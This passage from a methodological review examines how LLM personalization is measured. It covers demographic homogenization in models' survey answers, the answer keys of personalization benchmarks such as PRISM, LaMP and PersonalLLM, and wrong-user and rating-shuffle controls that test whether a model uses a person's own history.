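Ahn and colleagues compare a model's predictions with the population average. Zhong and colleagues compare them with the average of the person's group and conclude that demographic profiles improve a model's scores by removing what is individual about each user.

The study used 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Seven models answered the questions in three conditions. In the first, a model had no information about the user. In the second, it received a profile with the user's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation about careers or investments that revealed the same attributes along the way.

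Alignment in this study is the correlation between a model's 55 answers and a respondent's own, averaged over respondents. The same kind of per-person correlation reached 0.89 in the worked example without distinguishing one person from another. With no information about the user, the models scored between 0.34 and 0.60, even though each model gave the same default answers for everyone. Part of this correlation may come from the question format. Some scales run from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10, so unless the answers are first put on a common scale, staying within each question's range produces some correlation.

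To measure the pull toward the group, Zhong and colleagues compute a homogenization rate:

homogenization rate = share of users for whom distance(M, C) < distance(H, C)

M is the model's list of answers for a user, H is the user's own list, and C is the group centroid, which is the group's median answer to each question. The rate is the share of users whose simulated answers are more typical of their group than their real answers are. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another random group member. By symmetry, that member is closer to the centroid than the user is about half the time, so the researchers take 50% as the human baseline.

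| Model | Alignment: no information | Alignment: profile | Alignment: dialogue (careers, investments) | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486, 0.500 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527, 0.552 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593, 0.577 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575, 0.587 | 67% | 52% |
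| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532, 0.532 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539, 0.574 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603, 0.595 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models, and those five also had homogenization rates above 50%. Dialogue lowered the rate for every model. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles trigger stereotypes and that conversation partly restores the individual.

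They support the first claim with a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the users 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate each time, to see how high it would be for random groups. For the same five models, the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled rates for all six attributes. This is good evidence that the models used the demographic information.

It doesn't show that demographics account for most of the homogenization. Zhong and colleagues report the gap between real and shuffled groups in standard deviations of the shuffled rate, and for GPT-5.1 the average gap was 5.4. If that standard deviation were one percentage point, the real groups would explain about 5 points of GPT-5.1's 81% rate, and the other 76 would remain with shuffled groups. A model that gives everybody moderate answers is close to the centroid of any large group. Qwen2.5-7B, for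 example, had a rate of 69%, but the permutation test found a significant effect for only three of the six attributes.

### Distance from the group is not closeness to the person

The larger conclusion, that the models sacrificed individuality, is doubtful because the profiles contained only demographics. A model had no individual information to discard and could not tell apart two users with identical attributes, such as Ana and Marta. Such a system does treat people as interchangeable, and that may be a good reason not to build one.

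The 50% baseline is also the wrong target for a predictor. A model would match it by imitating a random member of the user's group, which would roughly double the squared error of predicting the group average. Good predictions vary less than real answers because they leave out the noise. Suppose a model predicted everyone's stable views perfectly, 39% of the variance in answers was noise, as in the twin survey, and the 55 questions were independent with bell-shaped answers. Its homogenization rate would be above 99%, even though its predictions would be as accurate as possible. Real survey questions overlap, which would lower the rate, but with the equivalent of 20 independent questions it would still be over 90%.

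A low homogenization rate may just mean that a model makes large errors. With profiles, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, 28%, and also the lowest alignment.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1 in which they added statements about the user's values, drawn from the user's survey answers, to the profile. The homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%. They suggest that the statements served as further demographic clues, but note that one model and one setup are not enough to confirm this. Because the statements were true of the individual, better predictions could also have raised the rate. We would need to know whether the model's answers also moved closer to the user's own to distinguish between these explanations.

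The dialogues have the same limitation as the profiles. GPT-5 played each user from the demographic profile alone, so it invented any opinion or worry it added. In one dialogue, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which certificate will raise his pay fastest. The question makes him sound like a particular person, but the real respondent never asked it. Such details can move a model's answers away from the group centroid, but not systematically toward the respondent's answers.

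The alignment scores support this. For five of the seven models, alignment was lower with dialogue than with profiles on both topics, and for four models it was lower than with no user information. GPT-5.1's answers became more distinctive but less like those of the people they were supposed to represent. Its homogenization fell from 81% to 32%, one of the largest falls, while its alignment dropped from 0.613 to 0.539 with the career dialogues and 0.574 with the investment ones. Its default answers, which were the same for everyone, had scored 0.584.

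Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, a public collection of people's chats with language models. This is a fairer test, because real users reveal things about themselves. Answers from three of the four models moved away from the group centroids when the conversation replaced the profile. But the comparison measured only distance from the centroids, so it doesn't show whether the answers moved closer to the users.

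The same study has better evidence of stereotyping. Zhong and colleagues divided the differences between groups in the models' answers by the differences between the real groups. A model that faithfully reported each group's typical answers would have a ratio of 1, and shrinking its predictions toward the population average would bring the ratio below 1. When given profiles, four models had ratios between 1.40 and 1.77, so they considerably exaggerated the differences between groups. GPT-5.1's answers were typical of each group, with a homogenization rate of 81%, but its ratio was 0.95, so overall it did not exaggerate those differences.

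## What do personalization benchmarks measure?

To score a personalized model, researchers need an answer key that records what each user wanted. Some keys consist of choices that real people made or texts they wrote in the past. Others come from simulated users, or from preferences that a model made up for a persona, a short description of a fictional person. If the key contains a real person's choices, a model has to predict that person's choices to score well. If another model wrote the key for a persona described as a 34-year-old woman with a nursing degree, a good guess about such women may be enough.

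### Choices by real people

PRISM, the collection of chats that Zhong and colleagues drew on, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, about their demographics, their values and what they want from a language model. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

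These are real preferences, but it is hard to isolate what is personal in them. Participants wrote their own prompts, so only one person rated each response, and there is no average rating across people to subtract. A model can therefore score better by learning what people generally dislike, such as refusals to answer, which significantly lowered ratings.

Group membership may also help predict ratings. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 participants also gave quite different rankings. The paper's main text has no demographic-only baseline. One would probably do better on PRISM than on ordinary chat, because two thirds of PRISM's conversations were meant to be about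 values or controversies, where groups often differ more.

A profile of stated preferences might not do much better. In the survey, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. These ratings correlated only weakly with how they judged the same qualities in their conversations.

A benchmark also can't measure personal preferences if the responses it offers are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, their choices can't reveal the difference. The researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries hand-picked responses that expressed different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country.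 When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, all of them leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for four responses that represent diverse values. This raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used the method to build Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons by picking the best of four responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

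At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can calculate how popular each response was and test whether a model predicts who disagrees with the majority. The main text again has no demographic-only baseline. A country label alone might do fairly well, since the responses were designed to differ in values, which also vary between countries. But the survey found variation within countries, so this baseline would probably leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

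### Do 115 users really disagree?

Researchers can also use real choices to rank models separately for each person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They kept the 115 users with at least 25 votes, out of 13,383 in a public dataset.

Gârbacea and colleagues rated 20 models for each user in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, moves a model's rating up or down after every vote. The Bradley–Terry method fits all of a user's votes at once, using the same logistic formula as a reward model. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that aggregate leaderboards mislead most users.

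These users cast so few votes that much of the disagreement could be noise. They averaged 59 prompts each. Every vote involves two models, so a user with 59 votes judges each of the 20 models about six times, and a user with 25 votes judges each only two or three times. Suppose all 115 users had exactly the same taste. Their rankings would still differ by luck, and the expected correlation with the true ranking would be roughly

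√(V / (V + 4/n))

Here n is the number of votes per model, and V is the variance of the models' true strengths on the logistic scale. If those strengths have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, V is 0.33, and the expected correlation is 0.58 with six votes per model and 0.41 with two and a half. The observed 0.43 is within that range, so the users may not differ. If the standard deviation is 150 points, the range is 0.56 to 0.73. The observed correlation would then be below the range, and the users might really differ. The formula is approximate and ignores ties, which would lower the expected correlation.

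The Bradley–Terry figure is harder to interpret. The Elo result shows that the votes contain information about the common ranking, but Bradley–Terry recovers almost none of it, probably because the method is unstable with so little data. For example, if a user prefers a model in all three of its comparisons, the standard Bradley–Terry estimate of that model's strength is infinite. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the method is more sensitive to individual preferences.

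The paper's significance tests compare the correlations with zero, the value expected for random rankings. A better comparison would be with simulated users who all share the overall ranking and cast as many votes as the real users. Another check would be to split each user's votes in half. If tastes are personal, the two halves should agree better with each other than with other people's votes. The paper's results include neither check.

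Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted each user's Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, with 35% less error than assigning everyone the average ratings. That could be evidence of real differences between users, but they tuned the predictor on the same 18 users they tested it on, and it had 778 inputs per user but only 97 users to learn from. Topics are also one of the simpler explanations, since someone who asks about programming may just prefer models that program well.

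### Past texts and labels

LaMP, which Salemi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses text and labels that people have already produced. *PROPER* (2025) describes tasks in which a model predicts which of 15 tags a user gave a movie, or what score a reviewer gave a product, based on the text of the review. In other tasks, the model writes a headline for a journalist's article or a title for a researcher's abstract, or turns a neutral version of a tweet back into the original. The remaining two tasks involve citations and emails. The model also receives earlier items by the same person. The average history ranges from about 16 tweets to more than 180 reviews, according to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026).

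Many of the right answers are fairly obvious from the input. A review that calls a blender "the worst I have ever owned" probably came with one star, whoever wrote it. For the writing tasks, the usual metric is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's. If the real headline is "Senate Delays Vote on Climate Bill" and a model without the user's history writes "Senate Postpones Climate Bill Vote", four words match. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of words in both headlines, or 8/11, which is about 0.73 out of 1.

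LaMP doesn't directly support a demographic-only baseline, because its user histories contain only texts and labels, not attributes such as age or gender. The more serious alternative explanations for a model's performance are that it relies on the input itself, on the topics in the history or, for product ratings, on the user's habit of rating high or low. Experiments that swap users' histories test some of these explanations.

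LaMP offers a time-based and a user-based split of its data. In the time-based split, which *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) uses, the same users appear in training and testing, and the model predicts their later items. The user-based split, which *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) uses, tests the model on new users. Only the user-based split rules out high scores that come from memorising users seen in training. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports time-based results.

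### Responses written to a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines real questions with synthetic answers. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different person, come from a dataset that also contains the askers' earlier posts. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. A language model wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. A reward model gets a question right if it scores the response that followed the rubric higher, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

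The models in this test received only the question and the responses, with no information about the user. The best result was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that reward models struggle with personalization. With the rubric in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. A model without information about the user can therefore score about halfway between guessing and the result with the rubric.

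Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and things that most people want, such as a clear structure. The responses also differ in general quality. Human raters scored responses that followed the rubric between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the subject, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. The two kinds differ in style as well. A simple classifier based only on the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" could distinguish them 61–65% of the time. Ordinary reward models probably didn't rely on such cues, though, because their accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points when Ma and colleagues had all the responses reworded.

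Adding the user's history did not reliably help. Pasting it into the prompt lowered the scores of ordinary reward models. Training another model to infer a rubric from the history worked better, and often better than using no history. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five kinds of personalized reward model. Histories raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the underlying model had 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 when it had 3 billion.

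The benchmark also appears to be a weak guide to how useful a reward model is in practice. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to steer a small language model and compared the results with the reward models' benchmark rankings. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this low are weak evidence of a relationship.

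Like LaMP, this benchmark has no demographic fields from which to build a baseline. Even a perfect score would not show that a model had learned someone's stable taste, because each user has only one question and the rubric describes what that person needed at the time. One rubric, for instance, requires advice on communicating with a supervisor, which reflects a problem at work and may have little to do with the asker's lasting preferences.

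### Simulated users and borrowed answer keys

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, do without human users. They collected eight responses from strong models to each of 10,402 prompts and had ten existing reward models score them. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of the ten:

user's score = w₁ × (score from reward model 1) + … + w₁₀ × (score from reward model 10)

A mixture with random weights represents each user, so researchers can create as many users as they like. A system does well if its responses get high scores from its users' mixtures.

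Zollo and colleagues chose this method partly because asking a model to imagine people produced overly uniform preferences. When they had one reward model choose responses on behalf of 1,000 personas, more than half of the personas got the same response for nearly 90% of prompts. With the mixtures, this happened for about half of prompts. They tried only one reward model, so other models might produce more variety.

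A demographic-only baseline couldn't beat the population average here, because the simulated users have no demographics. But guessing a user's type may still work well, because most users in the main experiments are close to one of ten types. The users' weights on the ten reward models are very uneven. Their squares add up to 0.7 on average, compared with 1 for an exact copy of one reward model and 0.1 for an equal mixture of all ten.

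An improvement on PersonalLLM may not reflect the user's taste. Llama 3 8B gave better responses when its prompt included responses the user had liked, but it also improved when the prompt instead included the user's least favourite responses, falsely labelled as favourites. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the examples helped because stronger models had written them.

To check realism, Zollo and colleagues had the simulated users answer opinion-survey questions. The users' answers resembled those of the US population, with a score of 0.839 out of 1. The score compares whole distributions of answers, so it can't show that any one simulated user resembles a real person. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are realistic.

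*MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) uses international surveys to build profiles of real people, each with 10 demographic traits and 23 values. A model then answers questions as if it were one of these people. The questions come from existing benchmarks about common misconceptions, social norms and stereotypes, and the right answers don't depend on the respondent. The benchmark therefore doesn't test predictions about the people it profiles, and a model that ignored the profile could get a perfect score.

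The results therefore show how much playing a role affects a model's accuracy. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.800 to 0.865 when it received profiles, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.900 to 0.788. All four models' scores without profiles are exact multiples of 0.1, which suggests that they come from about ten questions. If so, each of these changes equals roughly one question.

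Researchers could use the same surveys for a real test of personalization. They could hide one of a respondent's answers, then compare a prediction based on all the other traits with one based on the ten demographic traits alone. Tehenan and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Preferences written for a persona

In some benchmarks, a model generates both the users and their preferences. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,504 personas and 12,239 conversations, generated with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, in which the personas reveal their personality, job and leisure interests. In the first task, a model comforts a persona after an upsetting event, and the right answer is a coping strategy that suits the persona's personality. In the second, the model decides whether a persona's interests are the kind usually associated with their occupation.

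The answer key for the first task is based on psychological research linking coping strategies to personality traits. GPT-5 mini could choose only from the strategies listed for a persona's personality, so no persona in VIBE-Bench copes in a way that is untypical of their personality. The task therefore rewards correct guesses about groups, though the groups are personality types rather than demographic groups. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the links are "population-level regularities" and warn that they shouldn't override what a user says.

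Six models did poorly on this task. On average, they chose the right strategy 21.5% of the time with no history, 18.4% with the full history and 24.2% with a summary of it. With only 128 test personas, these differences may well be noise. On the second task, models scored 50% with no history, which is no better than guessing, and 84% after fine-tuning.

Demographics would probably contribute little to scores on either task. Jiang and colleagues gave each occupation two personas with matching interests and two with mismatched ones, so guessing from occupation alone would score 50% on the second task. Age and gender would help on the first task only if GPT-5 mini had linked them to the personalities the researchers assigned.

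The table compares the benchmarks and the Chatbot Arena study. "No attributes" means the data lack the demographic fields needed for a baseline.

| Benchmark | Source of the right answer | Users | Test users unseen? | Demographic-only baseline reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The user's ratings | Real | Depends on the split | Not in the main text |
| Community Alignment | The user's choices | Real | Depends on the split | Not in the main text |
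| Personalized Benchmarking | The user's votes | Real | Yes, but also used for tuning | No attributes |
| LaMP | The user's past texts and labels | Real | Only in the user-based split | No attributes |
| Personalized RewardBench | A rubric for the user's question | Real, with model-written responses | Yes | No attributes |
| PersonalLLM | A random mixture of reward models | Simulated | Yes | No attributes |
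| MTPA | Fixed answers from other benchmarks | Real profiles, played by a model | No training involved | No |
| VIBE-Bench | Rules about personality, jobs and interests | Simulated | Yes | No |

### How a stereotype can score as success

Persona benchmarks can be circular if models fill every role:

1. One model receives a demographic sketch, such as "retired teacher, aged 70", and invents preferences to go with it.
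2. The system under test receives the same sketch, or a conversation that reveals it, and adapts its answer.
3. Another model judges whether the answer suits the persona.

The model that writes the answer key, the model being tested, and the model that grades the responses have all learned from similar text, so they may all associate being retired with liking long explanations. If so, the answer key lists that preference, the tested model gives retired users long explanations, and the grader marks them as correct. The tested model gets credit for personalization even though no retired people were asked what they prefer.

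Suppose that 60% of retired people prefer long explanations, but the first model gives this preference to 95% of retired personas. A system that always gives retired users long explanations will be right for 95% of the personas but only 60% of the people. The benchmark also understates the value of learning about individual users, because knowing each user's preference perfectly would add only 5 percentage points on the personas, compared with 40 on real people.

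This kind of exaggeration is plausible. The personas in Zollo and colleagues' experiment mostly agreed with one another, and several of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested exaggerated the differences between real groups.

Some benchmarks use models at every stage. PersonaLens, as *PREF* (2025) describes it, simulates the users' profiles and has pairs of model agents score the personalization. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a jury of three models from different labs, which is not shown the persona's true preferences. It also uses a fixed calculation, instead of a model, to check the answers against the persona's plan. This keeps the judges' stereotypes out of that check, but any stereotype that the persona generator wrote into the plan remains.

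*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that synthetic users and model judges may bias benchmarks or make systems look more capable than they are. Direct measurements of how much a shared stereotype inflates scores are hard to find. The nearest check is in *PERSONA* (2026), where model judges' ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of three human experts, but both were rating how strongly a text expressed certain personality traits. A judge can recognise an outgoing tone without knowing what a retired teacher wants. Ma and colleagues' model judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs, but the humans were applying the same rubrics as the judge.

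To measure the inflation, researchers would need real people whose demographics and preferences are both known, such as PRISM's participants. A model could write preferences for each participant from the demographics alone, and researchers could score the same system against both these invented preferences and the participant's real choices. The difference between the two scores would show how much the invented preferences inflate the system's score. Designers who have only personas can instead assign preferences at random, independently of the demographic sketch. Guessing from the sketch then does no better than chance, so the system has to use what the persona reveals in conversation.

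## Does the user's own history matter, or would a similar person's history do as well?

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses someone's history is to replace it with a stranger's, keep the question and the model fixed, and measure how much accuracy falls. This test is called a wrong-user control. If an assistant predicts Ana's choices just as well from Tom's history as from her own, it has learned nothing particular to her.

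Swapping in a stranger's history is a crude test, but it rules out some explanations. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, models had to pick the product that a customer had bought. Across 500 sessions, three models were about as accurate with a stranger's history of the same length as with no history, and substantially more accurate with the customer's own. The gain therefore didn't come from more text in the prompt, or from memorising which products go with which searches.

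Replacing a user's history with a random stranger's changes the topics as well as the person. Suppose Ana's past articles are about national politics and Tom's are about football, and a model has to assign a category to Ana's new article, "Ministers delay rail plan". Her history makes "politics" more likely and Tom's makes "sports" more likely, so accuracy falls when we swap them, even though any other political reporter's history might have worked as well as Ana's.

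### Closer replacements

Romanova and colleagues replaced the user's own history with four kinds of substitute, to separate the effect of a history's topic from the effect of whose history it is. Most of the substitutes were much more similar to the user's own history than a random stranger's would be.

| Replacement | How the researchers chose it | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | Another user's history, drawn at random | Owner, topics, tastes and often group |
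| Similar user | The history of a real user with similar articles | Owner, and topics to a smaller degree |
| Composite | Six articles from other users that together resemble the user's own | Owner, and the articles come from several people |
| Label-matched composite | As above, but each article has the same category as the one it replaces | Owner, and finer details of subject and style |

They measured how similar two histories were by converting each article into a list of numbers that represents its content, averaging the lists in each history, and computing the cosine between the two averages. A cosine of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. The mean cosine with the user's own history was 0.83 for random users, 0.90 for similar users, 0.95 for composites and 0.94 for label-matched composites.

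We also need to know how well a model does with no history. We could take a model trained with histories and hide them at test time. This avoids training a second model, but the first has learned to rely on histories. Alternatively, we could train a separate model that never sees a history and has to learn as much as it can from the question itself. Only a comparison with this separate model measures what histories add, because a developer who decided against using them would train the model without them.

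### Results on news articles

The main experiment used an older LaMP task in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories. The model was Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. Trainable components compressed six of the user's earlier articles into eight lists of numbers. The test set had 1,605 articles from 323 users, and the results are averages over three training runs.

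| History given to the model | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.36% | – |
| Label-matched composite | 78.44% | 0.9 |
| Composite | 78.19% | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.09% | 2.3 |
| Similar user's | 75.78% | 3.6 |
| None, hidden at test time | 74.54% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.24% | 10.1 |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's makes the model 10.1 points worse, but a model trained without any history is only 2.3 points worse. The other 7.9 points are lost because the stranger's history pushes the model toward the wrong categories. Hiding the history at test time also overstates its benefit, by a factor of about two.

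Most of the effect of the random swap came from the categories of the past articles. When Romanova and colleagues reduced each history to six category names with no text, accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own categories and 68.0% with a random user's. That 8.7-point difference is 86% of the difference with full histories. The model was doing more than copying the most common category in the history, which would have been right only 43.6% of the time. But a history helped only if it included the correct category. Compared with hiding the history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points for the 850 articles whose category appeared among the user's six past articles and lowered it by 0.7 points for the other 755.

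The researchers also used composites to test whether it matters that a history comes from a single person. They built a further set with a cosine of 0.90 to the user's history, the same as for similar users. Accuracy was 75.8% with both, so a composite of several people's articles worked as well as one real person's history that was equally close to the user's.

The 0.9-point advantage over the label-matched composite is the best candidate for something personal, but it is uncertain. One error estimate gives a range of 0.1 to 1.8 points, and another gives −0.3 to 2.1. Leftover differences in topic could also explain the advantage. On the other hand, reporters who cover the same subjects may share some tastes, so replacing one's history with another's could preserve part of what the model learned about the first. A small gap means that other people's histories can supply nearly everything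 the model used, which may include some real preferences.

### Users seen in training

Nearly all of the 323 test users had also contributed training data, so the model could have memorised them. Romanova and colleagues therefore split the users into two halves, trained a separate model on each half, and tested each model on both halves. The table shows the advantage of a user's own history in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

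| Compared with | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| History hidden at test time | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Label-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

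For unseen users, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.65. The interval includes both zero and gains of up to 2.2 points, so the result is inconclusive. These models had only half as many users to learn from, which may have made them worse at using a new person's history. Swapping in a random user's history lowered performance for unseen users by 7.9 points, which would have suggested strong personalization even though their own histories had no clear benefit over hiding the history.

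In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with each user's history replaced by that of one similar user, keeping the pairings fixed throughout. It reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as good as training with the right histories. When they then gave this model the users' real histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have learned to recognise each user by the borrowed history, though it may instead have adapted to the content of those histories.

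The study relies mainly on one task, which LaMP has since retired, and on short histories of six articles. The models were small, although the main conditions ranked in the same order with an even smaller model and when the researchers pasted the histories into the prompt. Sorting news into categories also leaves little room for taste, so a person's history might matter much more for an assistant that has to decide how long an answer should be.

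The evidence from other tasks is thinner. On four of them, even a random user's history did about as well as the user's own, so there was no gap for a more similar user's history to explain. In a small trial of movie tagging with unseen users, having a history helped, but it hardly mattered whose it was. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. This trial had one training run and no model trained without history, so it may exaggerate the benefit of having any history.

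### Other studies with closer strangers

Earlier work was more favourable to the user's own history. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave a small model past items from other users that were relevant to the current question. Compared with no history, these items helped on two LaMP tasks and hurt on four. Items drawn at random from the user's own history did better on most tasks. Topic alone can't easily explain this, although the other users' items probably matched the topic only loosely. They came from a random pool only as large as one average history, and a user's own history would normally contain closer matches because it is more concentrated on their usual subjects.

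Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) matched more carefully in *Less Is Personal*, replacing individual records with other users' records that were similar in content, length, date and relevance to the question. They then measured how much each history raised the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model gave to the user's real answer. Averaged over six LaMP tasks, the gain was 0.041 with the user's own records, 0.024 with matched strangers' records and 0.005 when they swapped the whole history. Matched strangers' records therefore produced about 59% of the gain. The remaining 41% may be personal, but this share is probably too high, because the system that selected the records had been trained to prefer those that outperformed their matched replacements. Using strangers' records lowered the tasks' own quality scores by less than 1%.

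*PRIME* (2025) reports the opposite pattern from the news study. In its main task, a model predicts which reply will persuade a given user on a debate forum where people invite others to change their minds. Replacing the user's history lowered performance most when the replacement came from the most similar user, and less when it came from a dissimilar one. If only topic mattered, a similar user's history should have done the least damage. The paper attributes the result to people who post about the same things but find very different replies persuasive, which leads the model to confidently apply the wrong preferences. This suggests that personal information matters more in some tasks than in others. But the experiment also swapped weights trained separately for each user, so it tests more than the history in the prompt.

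A large loss after a swap doesn't prove that personalization is useful. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined video recommenders that learn how much weight each user gives to the content of a video, such as its tags or music. In one system, swapping these weights between equally active users lowered accuracy by 4.64 points. But even with each user's own weights, the system was 0.69 points less accurate than one that used the same weights for everyone. The personal weights depended on the same internal description of the user as the rest of the system, and when the researchers gave the weights a separate input, the loss from swapping almost disappeared. They recommend comparing a personalized system both with itself after a swap and with the best system that treats everyone alike, and reporting both results.

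Zheng and colleagues also checked that their test could have found real preferences. They planted artificial preferences of varying strength in the data, and the personal weights recovered the stronger ones more accurately. Such a check makes a wrong-user control that finds no difference much more convincing.

### Shuffling a person's own ratings

Even a perfectly matched stranger may tend to rate higher or lower than the user. If Marta gives nearly everything four or five stars and a stranger gives two or three, swapping in the stranger's history will hurt predictions of her ratings even if the model has learned nothing about what she likes. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, avoids this problem by keeping the user's own history and shuffling the ratings among the items they rated. The shuffled history has the same items and ratings, and therefore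 the same average, but it no longer shows which items the person liked.

A toy model from the paper explains why the test is needed. Each rating is

y = 3 + a + bx

Here x is 1 if an item has some feature and −1 if it doesn't. The user's general tendency, a, is either 1 (rates high) or −1 (rates low). Their taste for the feature, b, is either ½ or −½. Suppose the items are responses and the feature is length, so x is 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. Marta has a = 1 and b = ½, and Ana has a = −1 and b = −½.

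| | Ana, long | Ana, short | Marta, long | Marta, short | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Prediction with no history | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Prediction from the user's average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Prediction from average and taste | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

A predictor that uses only each user's average rating halves the error and cuts the squared error from 1.25 to 0.25. But it gives a person's long and short responses the same score, so it can't help an assistant choose which to write. Shuffling the ratings within each user's history leaves its predictions unchanged because the average stays the same, but would make a predictor that had learned the user's taste less accurate. If Ana's history has two long responses rated 1.5 and two short ones rated 2.5, a shuffle might give each length one rating of 1.5 and one of 2.5, and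 the history would no longer show her preference for short responses.

Gupta applied the test to two language models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Phi-4, using 200 users from each of two datasets. For each person in Coat, the models received 24 coat ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, along with the coats' attributes. For each person in MovieLens, they received 24 movie ratings and the movies' genres, but no titles. The table gives the average error in points on the rating scale.

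| Information used | Coat, Qwen | Coat, Phi | MovieLens, Qwen | MovieLens, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.694 | 1.236 | 1.029 | 0.986 |
| Shuffled ratings | 1.218 | 1.115 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Real ratings | 1.074 | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| User's average, without a language model | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.839 | 0.839 |

On Coat, shuffling raised the error by 0.144 for Qwen and 0.205 for Phi, and both effects were statistically clear. Both models therefore used information about which coats a person had liked. Phi put 59.9% of pairs of coats in the right order with real ratings and Qwen 55.0%, but neither did better than chance with shuffled ratings.

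However, much of the apparent benefit of a history remained when the ratings were shuffled. Qwen kept 77% of its improvement over no history, and Phi kept 37%. Without a history, Qwen's guesses were 1.4 points too high on average, and any list of the person's ratings helped to correct that. Predicting the person's average rating for every coat, which requires no language model, was more accurate than Qwen with the full history.

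On MovieLens, the increases were only 0.020 and 0.029, and the intervals included zero once Gupta adjusted for the number of comparisons. Shuffling also made little difference to a ridge regression fitted to each user's ratings (0.845 to 0.865), so the small increases may be due to a lack of usable information about taste in 24 ratings and a list of genres, rather than to the language models. Both language models did worse here than predicting the user's average rating.

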